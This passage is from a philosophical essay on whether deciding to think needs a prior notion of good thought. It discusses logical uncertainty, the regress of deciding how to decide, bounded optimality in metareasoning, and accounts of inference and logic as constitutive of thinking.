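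A more ambitious response treats unawareness as a computational limit. On this view, the advisers simply had not finished computing what followed from their knowledge, and their uncertainty about the rest is ordinary logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent compares two options, and let $v$ be its current estimate of how much better the first one is. New considerations will move $v$ up or down. Assume that the agent can't predict the direction, as the reflection principle requires, and let $R$ be the variance it assigns to its final estimate, which equals the total squared movement it expects from all the thinking it could still do. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the probability that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking:

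$$P(\text{reversal})\le\frac{1}{1+v^2/R}.$$

If $v$ is 10 and $R$ is 100, the limit is 50%. If $R$ falls to 25, the limit is 20%, and if it falls to 4, the limit is about 4%. The agent can keep thinking until the limit is below some tolerance and then act. It doesn't need to identify the remaining considerations, only to estimate how far they are likely to move one number. The chess program Stockfish follows a related rule of thumb and searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing.

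The inequality is sound, but the agent must estimate $R$. It could extrapolate from the movements so far, assuming that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. If the last ten considerations each moved $v$ by less than 1, the agent will infer that little movement remains. If the eleventh would have moved it by 30, the estimate of $R$ is wrong, and the agent will be falsely reassured when it applies the inequality. The assumption about order is plausible for familiar decisions, where people have some idea of what matters, but it is weakest when they are unaware of the most important considerations.

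The rule also compares two options that the agent already has. Cao Cao's advisers could have become quite sure that a balance was better than butchery, seen no prospect of changing their minds, and stopped thinking without ever considering the boat. The proposal seems reasonable as a rule for when to stop comparing a settled pair of options, but it is less useful for deciding whether to look for a third.

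### What a thinker chooses

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that people can choose to think about something but cannot choose which thought comes. They can set their minds to a question, repeat some key words to themselves, or drag their attention back when it strays. Then they wait, and a thought comes or it doesn't. Strawson compares the thought's arrival to a dart entering the dartboard, which results from an action but is not itself an action. In one of his examples, he resolves to think something, without yet knowing what, and finds himself thinking that swifts live their lives on the wing.

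If Strawson is right, an agent cannot choose particular thoughts, so when it decides to think, it ranks ways of setting its mind to work. This would help with the problem of unforeseeable answers, because a person can compare an hour of thinking about the elephant with an hour of thinking about something else without foreseeing any of the resulting thoughts.

Defenders of mental action think Strawson asks for too much control. In *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Seli (2017) points out that someone who knew exactly which thought was coming would not need to do the thinking. A person who divides 288 by 12 intends to reach the quotient, but can't yet intend to think "24". The description "288 divided by 12" specifies the answer without revealing it, and Meno's dilemma can be resolved in the same way. Seli would count reaching the answer as an action that a person performs by performing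 another.

Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, argues that Strawson's reasoning would also rule out bodily action, because nobody chooses the exact path or grip force of a hand that reaches for a glass. The preparatory steps that Strawson does count as actions also include silently picturing words and rehearsing inferences, which seem as automatic as the thoughts he excludes. Wu draws a comparison with a pianist who practises a difficult passage until the left hand plays it automatically. The pianist does this to play the whole piece as intended, and still controls the performance once the passage is automatic.

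Peacocke's *Mental Action* makes a better case for the original argument. It holds that an intention sets a standard of success for whatever a person does to carry it out. Peacocke's example is a player of Mad Libs, a game of filling the gaps in a story, who needs an adjective. A few nouns come to mind, so the player calls up more words until "squishy" arrives. The player did not choose "squishy" in advance, but the intention to think of an adjective guided the search and determined what would count as finishing it. On this account, anyone who thinks intentionally has a standard before the thought arrives.

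This supports only a weak version of the argument's conclusion. The player's standard, that the word should be an adjective, applies only to this task and doesn't separate a funny adjective from a dull one. Strawson's intention to think something or other would set a standard that any thought could meet.

Some thinking has no such intention behind it. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, cites estimates that people's minds wander for 30% to 50% of their waking hours. Junker argues that mechanisms in the mind monitor, evaluate and regulate this wandering, which would explain how it serves a person's goals, though some philosophers consider it passive and unguided. If Junker is right, a wandering mind has an implicit standard that it can apply to a thought after the thought occurs. Such a standard can be useful without a forecast of the thought or the advance ranking that the third premise requires.

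### Attention as a choice

Elga and Rayo offer a formal model of an agent that chooses its next thought without foreseeing it. They begin with John Watson, who has until noon to solve a hard logic problem or Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is clearly rational for him to look. But under standard decision theory, which leaves no room for logical uncertainty, the slight effort of looking is wasted.

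If Watson's probabilities didn't have to respect logic, he could rationally consider "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo show that, with a single set of probabilities, requiring him to respect only the obvious inferences can commit him to unobvious ones too. Suppose each line of a long proof obviously follows from the one before. Watson must then give each line at least as high a probability as the previous one, so the last line gets at least as high a probability as the first, even if it would take a logician hours to see the connection.

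Elga and Rayo's solution is to give the agent several probability functions, one for each condition it might be in. Two people may both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one can complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. The other can recall the spelling when thinking of the word, but not when given the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent each person by a table that pairs conditions with probability functions. A rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility according to the function for its current condition.

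When the agent thinks by attending to some sentences together, the obvious logical relations among them become available, and every function in the table updates on that information. In a second case, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. Watson works through the sentence piece by piece and finds that its first half amounts to "it is sunny" and its second half to "it is windy and not sunny". The sentence is a contradiction, so he declines the bet.

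Suppose Watson initially gives the sentence a 30% chance of being true and expects thinking to settle the matter. Taking the bet immediately is worth £25 on average. Thinking first is worth £28.50, because he can then keep his £5 whenever the sentence is false. So it is rational for him to think first as long as it costs him no more than £3.50. He can work this out without foreseeing the steps, because all that matters to him is whether he finds the sentence true or false.

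Elga and Rayo also apply expected utility to each step. Partway through, Watson could examine a new part of the sentence, return to an old part, or dwell on a childhood memory. If he thinks it likely that only the new part will bring new insight, and he cares enough about the money, he should examine that part next, even if he has no idea what the insight will be.

Elga and Rayo acknowledge in a note that, to calculate the value of attending to a particular sentence, Watson would have to bring it to mind, and so would already be doing what he was deciding whether to do. They avoid this problem by treating the table and the calculation as a theorist's description of Watson from outside. The ranking therefore exists before the thought, as the third premise says, but Watson need not represent it. He could represent a coarser ranking, with entries such as "some part I haven't looked at yet".

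The model covers information that an agent has but can't currently use, not real unawareness. Every function in the table ranges over the same set of possible worlds, and new information can only rule some of them out. A theorist who knows about the boat could include it in a table for Cao Cao's advisers and describe them as unable to access it, but none of the advisers could have written that table beforehand.

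### When a test is needed

An agent that intends to search until it succeeds needs an answer test to tell when it has succeeded. This applies to factoring 8,051, where the agent could search a finite list of candidates, and to the elephant problem, where the advisers had no such list but could see that the boat would work once they heard of it. The agent needs the test by the time it finds a candidate, which may be some time after it starts thinking.

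A reasoning system does not need a prior notion of good thought to decide to run a procedure that ends by itself, such as calculating a digit of π. The decision depends on how reliable the procedure is and how long it takes.

A rough expectation that thinking will be worthwhile has to be enough to start on a question such as what a number is, since nobody could begin if they first needed a test that confirms the right answer. An agent can form that expectation about something as loosely described as "an hour on this problem" before it has any output, so unforeseeable answers do not refute the third premise. But an agent that bases the expectation on past hours must have been able to tell which of them were worthwhile. Cao Cao's advisers could tell by counting coins, but a philosopher who wants only to understand numbers has to count something else, such as the bad definitions eliminated.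 Counting those as progress already requires some view of what makes a definition bad.

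## The regress of deciding how to decide

A philosopher who counts refuted definitions as progress may have reached that view by thinking about what makes a definition bad. But the philosopher had to choose that line of thought over others, and if a standard guided the choice, we can ask where that standard came from. The argument's fifth premise is that such standards cannot always come from earlier chosen thinking, because the series of choices would never end.

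### How much to save

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, considers someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description of the problem, $D_0$, the options are amounts of money. But the saver could think before picking an amount, perhaps by looking up a rule of thumb or building a spreadsheet, so a fuller description, $D_1$, includes these methods as options. The saver could also spend an evening finding out which method is likely to work best, which adds the options in $D_2$. There are several ways to compare the methods, which leads to $D_3$, and so on. Each description improves on the last for the same reason that $D_1$ improves on $D_0$, so it is hard to justify stopping at any of them.

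In everyday life people stop anyway. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin tries to explain what would make it rational to stop. Roughly, he argues that a person may act once another round of deliberation is no longer obviously better than taking an available option. A saver with a decent spreadsheet who sees no clear gain in another evening of comparing methods can therefore pick an amount. The word "obviously" suggests that the saver should be able to see whether the gain is clear without working it out, even though this judgment looks like one more small deliberation.

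Thorstad says a solution should identify which problem the saver really faces, show that this problem usually has a rational option, and explain how someone with limited time and brainpower could face it. He notes that the hierarchy describes the saver's situation and need not be anything the saver has in mind. This matters for the fifth premise, which is about what happens inside an agent. Even if a theorist can write an endless list of problems for the saver, it doesn't follow that the saver has to work through an endless series of thoughts.

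### What another level costs

Thinking about how to think can save a lot of time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how to divide time between planning a computation and carrying it out. For example, suppose a calculation takes 100 minutes without planning and 100/(1+m) minutes after m minutes of planning. The total time is lowest when one more minute of planning saves one minute of calculation. That happens at m = 9, with 9 minutes of planning and 10 of calculation, for a total of 19 minutes instead of 100.

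A saver who plans for 5 minutes out of habit needs about 21.7 minutes in total. Planning has saved this person 78 minutes, but finding the ideal planning time would save only another 2.7, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than that. Thorstad thinks that, in general, the effort needed to solve each problem in the hierarchy rises rapidly with the level, while the benefits soon shrink. But the benefits also depend on how good the existing habit is. Someone who always plans for an hour needs 61.6 minutes and would save over 42 of them by finding the ideal planning time.

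Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give a more formal analysis of how much computation metareasoning takes in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. One of their examples is a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment it can follow its current plan or wait while its planning program runs for another step. To choose well, it has to consider both its surroundings and the exact state of the planning program. Lin and colleagues prove that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, so if the planner needs n steps, the optimal choice needs at most a constant times some fixed power of n. If that power were 2, a planner that needs a thousand steps could require a million steps of metareasoning, and another level of the same kind could require a trillion.

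Despite the theorem, Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more work than the planning problem, so the rover would also have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which leads to a regress of problems that each take more computation than the last. Their proof also sets up the metareasoning problem by running the planner to the end and recording every state it passes through, by which point the rover has its plan and no longer needs to decide whether to make one. They also assume that the rover knows in advance how its planner will progress, which it normally doesn't.

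Even at the first meta level, deciding how to think can be very hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gives the example of a newspaper company that has one fleet of delivery trucks in each of three cities and a few hours of computing time to improve their routes. The company knows exactly how much each fleet would save after any amount of computing. With five hours, the best it can do is save 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should ignore both and spend all six on the third, for a saving of 4. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that allocating time in this way is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this type in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

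In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot stands at the edge of a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, all equally likely. It gains 2 by climbing down a staircase, 1 by jumping over a hole and nothing by walking away, and a wrong guess destroys it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since only a staircase could be indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time for. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

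These results are about the hardest cases, and they cover only one meta level. The newspaper company's problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city always saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not arguing against metareasoning. The results do suggest that a real agent can't count on finding the optimal choice at any level above the bottom, and has to use a method that takes less computation at some level.

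Horvitz and Breese give an example that takes less computation. In one of their models, the quality of an answer after t seconds of computing is $1-e^{-kt}$, and each second of delay reduces the net value by c. The best time to stop is $-\ln(c/k)/k$. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Evaluating the formula takes 0.01 seconds, however hard the underlying problem is. A program that first computed whether to use the formula could therefore save at most 0.01 seconds, which is worth 0.0004.

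The formula ends the regress only if its inputs are right. Suppose k is really 0.05 but the program uses 0.1. It still stops after 9.16 seconds, and its net value is almost exactly zero. Stopping after 4.46 seconds would have given about 0.02. Another level of thought would gain little by making the formula faster, but it could gain a good deal by checking k. In practice, the program stops at the formula because its designers decided it should.

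### Following the levels to infinity

Economists sometimes model people of limited rationality by assuming that they choose the best procedure for deciding. This seems inconsistent, because finding the best procedure may be harder than the original decision, and adding a procedure for choosing procedures doesn't help. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) responds by continuing the regress transfinitely, past every finite level. The problem $D_\omega$ comes after $D_0$, $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on, and includes the options from all of them. The construction can continue from there.

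In the model Lipman arrives at, the saver has a view of every available option, including every way of improving that view. He argues that the saver must choose whatever seems best, because any further thinking is already among the options. The saver's rationality is still limited, since the option that seems best may not be best.

According to Thorstad, Mongin and Walliser described the saver's problem as a limit in a similar way. Mongin also studied whether the recommendations eventually agree, meaning that the rational option at every sufficiently high level leads to the same action at the bottom. He found that a solution exists only if the saver's procedure gives the same answer whatever the world is like. Such a procedure ignores evidence, so it is usually irrational.

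The conditions can be weaker in related problems. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers someone who is unsure how to evaluate their options, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. He proves that under fairly weak conditions this hierarchy converges to a precise value for each option. To illustrate convergence, suppose the saver's first round of reflection adds 1,000 to the recommended amount, the next adds 500, the next 250, and so on. The recommendations approach 2,000 above the starting point, and the saver can adopt that figure without working through the rounds.

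But the saver would need some reason to expect the adjustments to keep halving, and working out the limit itself takes thought. Thorstad objects that these models become less and less like any problem a limited person faces. A theorist can use a limit to work out what would be best with every level taken into account, but the limit doesn't give the saver a way to choose every thought that leads up to a decision, so it doesn't refute the fifth premise.

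### Judging the saver's thinking

Thorstad compares three ways to judge a person who has to stop deliberating at some point. One of them, the way of weakening, lowers the standard so that a decision is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster recommends stopping at some level and acting on a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. A saver who wants to accept the first satisfactory plan also has to decide what counts as satisfactory, in what order to look at plans, and when to change the target. Each of these decisions can require deliberation, so the regress seems to continue.

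Weakening also permits odd choices. Michael Slote, who defends a view of this kind, describes a homeowner who asks for a satisfactory price even though asking for more would add no delay or uncertainty. Thorstad can't see how turning down the extra money is rational, since the homeowner could at least give it away.

According to the way of indirection, a decision is rational if it was produced by a process that is rational to use. If it is rational for the saver to use a rule of thumb, then it is rational to save whatever amount the rule gives. This is the usual view among theorists of bounded rationality, including Herbert Simon. Combined with a limit model, it implies that whatever follows from the best option at the limit is also rational.

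Thorstad's counterexample is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the reader must find the price of the ball. Many intelligent people answer ten cents, but the right answer is five. People seem to notice the danger, since they take longer on such puzzles than on similar ones with no tempting wrong answer, and they feel less sure of being right. They may also be managing their thinking sensibly, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort, and anyone who checks only some will occasionally miss a mistake. If so, indirection implies that answering ten cents is rational. Thorstad thinks the answer and the reasoning behind it are irrational even if the decision not to check was fine.

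His own proposal, level separation, is to judge each level directly. An amount is rational if no other amount has higher expected utility, and a method is rational if no other method has higher expected utility once its costs are included. The saver faces a separate problem at each level where they have real options, which is probably only the first few. At the twelfth level, it may be rational to do nothing. The saver can solve each problem without first solving the one above it.

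The verdicts on method and amount can conflict. Suppose the best amount to save is 6,000, but the best method, given how long the others take, is a rule of thumb that recommends 5,000. The saver ought to use the rule and ought to save 6,000, but has no rational way to discover that 6,000 is the right amount. Thorstad accepts cases like this. They seem tolerable if the aim is to evaluate the saver, but they are less helpful to a saver who wants to know what to do next.

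His remark about psychology is the most useful part of his proposal for the fifth premise. On an increasingly popular view, people choose between ways of thinking largely by responding to feelings that arise as they think, such as a feeling of being right or of having made an error. On this view, they don't need any beliefs about their own reasoning. Those feelings would be an implicit standard that people did not decide to acquire.

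### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian avoid the hierarchy by changing what they evaluate. I. J. Good's Type II rationality requires the best deliberation for each decision, taking its cost into account. They object that selecting the best deliberation may itself be extremely expensive. Bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead. If $V(l,M,E)$ is how well program $l$ does when it runs on machine $M$ in environment $E$, the boundedly optimal program is

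$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,E),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run. Any thinking the program does about its own thinking takes time on the same machine, so $V$ already includes its cost. There is no further level to account for.

A small example of theirs shows what such a program can look like. A machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and produces an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine gets nothing if it has no action by then. A program that runs only the third procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3 and averages 0.21. One that runs only the second finishes in time with probability 0.5 and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three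 does better. So a boundedly optimal program can run the second procedure every time without considering alternatives, because the designer has already compared them.

Russell and Subramanian remove the need to decide in advance how long to think, though their method is slower by a constant factor. Their universal program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one unit of time, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well at any deadline t as a program designed for t, because the runs up to and including the first one of length t or more add up to less than 4t. But if each second of delay makes an answer less valuable and no signal marks a deadline, the designer also has to specify how good an answer should be before the program stops.

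But designers are limited too. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. They prove their results for very simple agents, and when they discuss learning, they place the learning algorithm outside the agent. A designer who searches for a good program faces the same problem as the saver, having to decide how long to search and by what method.

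If natural selection produced the agent, there was no designer to deliberate, and the regress ends there. But then the argument supports only the claim that an external standard came first. The agent that always runs the second procedure has no standard for thoughts and doesn't choose between them, so it is hard to count it as needing a notion of good thought before it can decide to think.

### What an agent has not tested

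In one parable, an agent spends much of its effort running a slow algorithm. It diverts some of that effort to designing a better one and almost immediately finds one that is far faster. Encouraged, it builds a procedure for deciding when to invest in design, then another for improving that procedure, and so on. After several rounds, the agent has not moved for a very long time, and a stupid but fast predator eats it. At each stage, one can ask whether the agent could have known beforehand if its investment was a good idea.

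After finding the faster algorithm, the agent can work out when the time it saves will exceed the time it spent looking, and so see in hindsight that the search was worthwhile. To know this in advance, it would have needed a belief about how often such searches succeed, and it would have formed that belief by some method. If it had never compared that method with any other, the method was in what some writers call its boundary, the methods an agent uses but has not itself tested against alternatives. For example, a company might review its projects, and also review how it runs those reviews, but never compare its method for the second kind of review with any other. That method is in its boundary. The company can move the method out by testing it against alternatives, but then whatever it uses for the test takes its place.

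An agent's understanding of its own methods probably gets cruder at higher levels, because each level has to cover everything below it with only a share of limited resources. A programmer might have detailed measurements of an algorithm, a rough idea of which research projects tend to work out, and only a slogan about how to spend a career. So the methods that influence everything else may be the ones the agent has examined least.

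An agent cannot review every judgement it makes. If every one-second judgement required a one-minute review, an hour of judgements would require sixty hours of reviews, and those reviews would contain judgements of their own. The agent could do better with a theory of quick judgements that was quick enough to apply while making them. It is unclear whether such a theory exists.

Examination stops in two places, a floor and a ceiling. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, has a fast way to evaluate positions, a slower search that uses those evaluations, and a fixed rule that adjusts the evaluations using training games. The evaluations are the floor, because everything else depends on them and they happen too quickly for the rest of the system to supervise. The training rule is the ceiling, because it is the outermost procedure and nothing in the program can revise it. Changing the evaluations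 tends to cause large changes in the processes that depend on them, while changing the training rule leaves the evaluations as they were, at least at first.

One could object that the evaluations are ordinary object-level processing and have nothing to do with the boundary. The training process does test them against alternatives, in a sense, so by the definition above they are at most a borderline case. The distinction seems even less clear in people, since quick habits often influence how a person revises their habits. Still, the distinction separates two things the regress could show. One is that a standard governs all the agent's other standards. The other is only that there are basic operations that every thought uses, which can come first without ranking anything.

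Turing reinforcement learning is an attempt to justify the boundary. The agent has a small fixed core attached to a computer, which the core treats as part of its environment. The agent learns by trial which programs are worth running, much as it learns which outside actions bring reward. It uses patterns simple enough to fit in the core to find and exploit more complicated ones, so it doesn't need a complete model of the world or of itself.

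A theorem about regret justifies the core. Regret is how much less reward the agent gets than it would have got from the best policy in some comparison class. If total regret after T rounds is provably at most $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. In the long run, then, the core can't do much worse on average than any policy in that class, even though it has not tested itself against them.

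This is better than stopping arbitrarily. But the proof depends on assumptions about the environment and on a comparison class, and somebody had to choose both. A bound on average regret also allows serious mistakes early on, so it would do little to help the agent in the parable. And if the agent checks the proof itself, it uses the core to do so. The theorem could give a designer good reason to build the agent, but the agent still didn't choose the core.

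### Rules need something to apply them

Gilbert Ryle used a regress like this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently only if they first consider a rule for what they are doing and then follow it. Ryle pointed out that considering a rule can also be done intelligently or stupidly. If it must be done intelligently, the person must first consider a rule for considering rules, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. He concluded that "theorizing is one practice amongst others", and that people can do many things intelligently without theorizing first.

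Someone who believes in inner rules can reply that a mind may consult a rule by steps too simple to be intelligent or stupid. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without first considering how to follow them. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that the steps that consult the rule run without any rule for selecting them.

Lewis Carroll makes a related point about logic in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a premise about all three, then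 one about all four, and so on without end. The Tortoise lacks the practice of drawing conclusions from premises, which no extra premise can provide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky extends this to minds in general in his essay *Created Already in Motion* (2008). No argument can persuade a rock, because a rock does nothing with arguments. Similarly, a system may conclude that an act is right and still do nothing if it lacks a mechanism that turns such conclusions into behaviour.

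Suppose the saver's instructions contain two sentences, "run the method with the highest value" and "the rule of thumb has the highest value". A system that only stores these sentences will do nothing. To act on them, it has to derive "run the rule of thumb" and then run it. Adding a third sentence, "do what these instructions say", doesn't help, because the system would only store that too. An explicit standard can therefore guide thinking only in a system that is already disposed to apply it. If the argument for a prior notion of good thought is about explicit standards, Carroll's point counts against it, since an explicit standard cannot be what first starts the thinking.

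### What the regress proves

Suppose an agent chose every computation it ran, and made each choice by running an earlier computation. Then every computation would have had another before it. If each takes at least some minimum time, an agent that has existed for a finite time can't have run them all. So at least one of its computations ran without the agent choosing it.

The minimum time is necessary for this conclusion. If a computation took a minute, the one that selected it half a minute, the one before that a quarter, and so on, the whole endless series would fit into two minutes. But physical machines can't perform arbitrarily short steps, and the results on the cost of metareasoning suggest that higher levels take more time, if anything. A circle doesn't avoid the conclusion either. An agent can use one procedure both to make decisions and to review itself, which removes the need for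 a separate procedure at each level. It still had to run the procedure once before the procedure could approve anything. (Whether such approval can justify the procedure is a different question.)

The conclusion of the regress argument is that some thinking or processing is never chosen. This implies a prior standard only if we add that the agent used some ranking to choose its first chosen computation. An agent that made this choice by tossing a coin would also be consistent with the argument. If the agent did use a ranking, it could not have come from earlier chosen thinking, because there was none, but it could have come from unchosen thinking. For example, someone who lies awake worrying about money might come to trust spreadsheets more than hunches without ever having decided to think about it. When they first decide to work out their savings, they already have a standard, but they have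 also done a lot of thinking, assuming that this kind of worrying counts as thinking. The fifth premise is therefore true but supports less than it appears to, because a standard need not come before all unchosen thinking or processing.

A system must be disposed to apply a ranking before it can choose its thoughts by one. This disposition, which Carroll's Tortoise lacks, can't be a standard for what makes a thought good, because it is compatible with any ranking. Consider a system that always runs whichever computation is at the top of a list. If someone reversed the list, so that the most useless computations were at the top, the system would run those instead.

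## What makes a process thinking and not mere output

The person who lay awake worrying about money came to prefer spreadsheets to hunches without ever choosing to think. The regress argument allows this because it applies only to chosen thinking. But someone who believes in a prior notion of good thought can also argue for it from the difference between thinking and mere output. A worried person thinks, while a program that prints random sentences about money presumably doesn't. If the difference is that worrying has to meet some standard and printing doesn't, then all thinking involves a standard, including thinking that nobody chose.

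This argument depends on a theory of what thinking is and does not need the premises about ranking and timing. Philosophers have several such theories, and they disagree about how much of the standard a thinker has to grasp.

### Taking premises to support a conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then "but there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, because cheerful thoughts regularly set off gloomy ones in this person, but the second isn't inferred from the first. Someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained has made an inference, and Boghossian wants to explain the difference.

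Boghossian's answer is the taking condition. As Junker presents it, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it for that reason. The depressive doesn't take having fun to be evidence of suffering, so that case doesn't count as inference under this condition. Boghossian also holds that people who reason are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others.

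If he is right, every inference seems to include a judgement that a step in thought is good, which is close to what the argument for a prior notion needs. But it is hard to say what taking is without starting a regress. If it is a further belief, in this case that wet streets support the conclusion that it rained, then that belief is one more premise. By the taking condition, the thinker would then need another belief, that all the premises together support the conclusion, and so on. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise exploits this regress.

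Boghossian instead suggests that taking consists in applying a rule, such as modus ponens, which allows a thinker to move from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Someone who applies the rule thereby treats the premises as supporting the conclusion and needs no extra belief about them. To avoid the regress that Ryle described, people must be able to follow some rules without first working out what the rules require. Boghossian is prepared to treat this ability as basic, with no further analysis. That stops the regress but leaves taking rather mysterious. It also makes the condition less useful to someone who thinks inference needs an explicit standard, because a person who follows a rule without consulting it has only an implicit standard.

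Other philosophers drop conscious taking. Among those Junker discusses are Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that the mind's architecture contains rules, such as modus ponens, that operate on sentence-like mental representations. Nicholas Shea describes steps that don't rely on a general rule. A person may go from "Cyrus is a dog" to "Cyrus barks" because dogs tend to bark, without ever having represented that generalisation. Unlike modus ponens, which works for any sentences p and q, this step depends on its subject matter and would fail for goldfish.

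Junker goes further and argues that people can reason with mental maps. For example, a traveller who learns that a bridge is closed may find a detour by picturing the area, without putting any of this into sentences. Junker counts this as reasoning because the conclusion responds to the earlier states, the steps respond to rational norms, and the traveller takes the conclusion to have support. This account keeps a form of taking but drops the requirement that reasoning apply rules to beliefs.

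Responding to a norm can be quite simple. If the traveller notices that the detour crosses the same river by another closed bridge, they drop the detour. A mechanism can abandon a conclusion that has lost its support without representing what support is. So philosophers who don't require conscious taking still require something that separates good steps from bad ones, but the thinker may be unable to say what it is.

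### Logic as a condition of thinking

In *The Value of Thinking and the Normativity of Logic*, Oza (2020) starts from the view that logic is partly constitutive of thinking, meaning that an activity is thinking only if it tends to conform to logical rules. On the strongest version of this view, a single violation would mean that the person was not thinking. Oza prefers a weaker version, on which a thinker needs only a disposition to conform. Tiredness, inattention or a complicated subject can keep the disposition from showing, just as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking.

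The reasoning is that nobody could have just one thought. To believe that the streets are wet, a person has to understand something about what would support that belief, what follows from it and what conflicts with it. Oza argues that nobody can see one thought as supporting another without some tendency to reason by modus ponens, or see two thoughts as conflicting without some aversion to believing contradictions. Someone with neither tendency might have images and impressions, but would have no thoughts.

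People do reason badly in experiments. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose the wrong cards. Oza replies that it is unclear whether these participants are reasoning about a conditional, and that a general disposition can fail in particular cases if something explains the failure. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test, because a supporter can usually find some explanation for a mistake.

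A thinker can have this disposition without knowing any logic. Oza borrows from Peacocke the idea that people find certain steps "primitively compelling", meaning that they find them compelling without needing to know why. If someone's keys are either at home or in the car, and they are not in the car, almost everyone will conclude that the keys are at home, including people who would be baffled by a general statement of the rule.

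Even if all this is correct, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to think logically. A move that breaks the rules of chess is not a chess move, but someone who doesn't want to play has no reason to care. Oza takes this objection from David Enoch, who directed it at a similar theory of action. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that the theory says all agents have. The shmagent can agree that it is not an agent and ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, a person could agree that without logic they would not be thinking, and ask why they should think.

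One reply is that anyone who asks for a reason is already thinking, so the question defeats itself. Oza rejects it because it only silences an objector and doesn't explain to someone who already accepts logic why logic has authority. Another reply is that people have an inner drive to think. But a drive to chop onions all day would not justify doing so. Oza concludes that a drive can justify what it leads to only if satisfying it is necessary for some minimal level of flourishing, as with eating.

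Oza therefore argues that logical rules are constitutive of thinking, that people need to think in order to flourish, and that rules constitutive of something people need in this way have authority over them. The argument follows Elizabeth Anscombe's account of promising. People could not make promises without a rule that they must be kept, and they need promises to cooperate, so the rule binds them.

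Oza admits to having no proof that flourishing requires thinking, but offers several reasons to believe it, including that it is hard to imagine a person who flourishes without thinking. A possible exception is someone who has given up thinking as a religious act, but that decision would itself be the product of thought. A referee suggested that a revelation might lead someone to stop thinking without any reasoning. Oza finds this possibility tenuous and says such a person might not be flourishing.

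Oza's account gives the argument for a prior notion some support. Just as a glass is fragile before it breaks, a thinker is disposed to find modus ponens compelling before making their first inference. If that disposition counts as a standard, it comes before all thinking, chosen or not. But it is a very limited standard. It favours "the keys are at home" over "the keys are in the car", but it doesn't favour thinking about keys over thinking about prime numbers, and it permits any number of valid but useless conclusions. Oza mentions the step from "p" to "if p, then p", and says that people have no obligation to take it because the question normally won't come up.

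The thinker's standard doesn't have to include the value of thinking either. Oza uses flourishing to explain why logic binds people, and it can bind them even if they never consider what thinking is good for. The explanation is also specific to human beings. A system with the logical dispositions but nothing that counted as flourishing might satisfy Oza's condition for thinking, but this account would give it no reason to think well.

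### From facts to "oughts"

A more ambitious argument is that anyone who makes a justified claim about what is the case must also accept a claim about what ought to be. Suppose someone believes there is a plate on their desk. Asked why, they say they can see it. Asked why that is a good reason, they say their eyes are working properly and give them accurate information about nearby objects. This answer relies on a view of what their eyes are for. They could try to test their eyes, but they would then rely on memory or another faculty with a function.

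The general argument has four premises.

1. A reflective, reasonable agent that makes a claim and can justify it believes that the claim came from something that reliably produces true claims.
2. That source includes the agent's own faculties and activities, such as seeing, remembering or checking a proof.
3. The agent therefore relies on itself to perform those functions well.
4. A reasonable agent that relies on itself to perform a function well accepts that it ought to perform it well.

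It follows that such an agent accepts at least one "ought".

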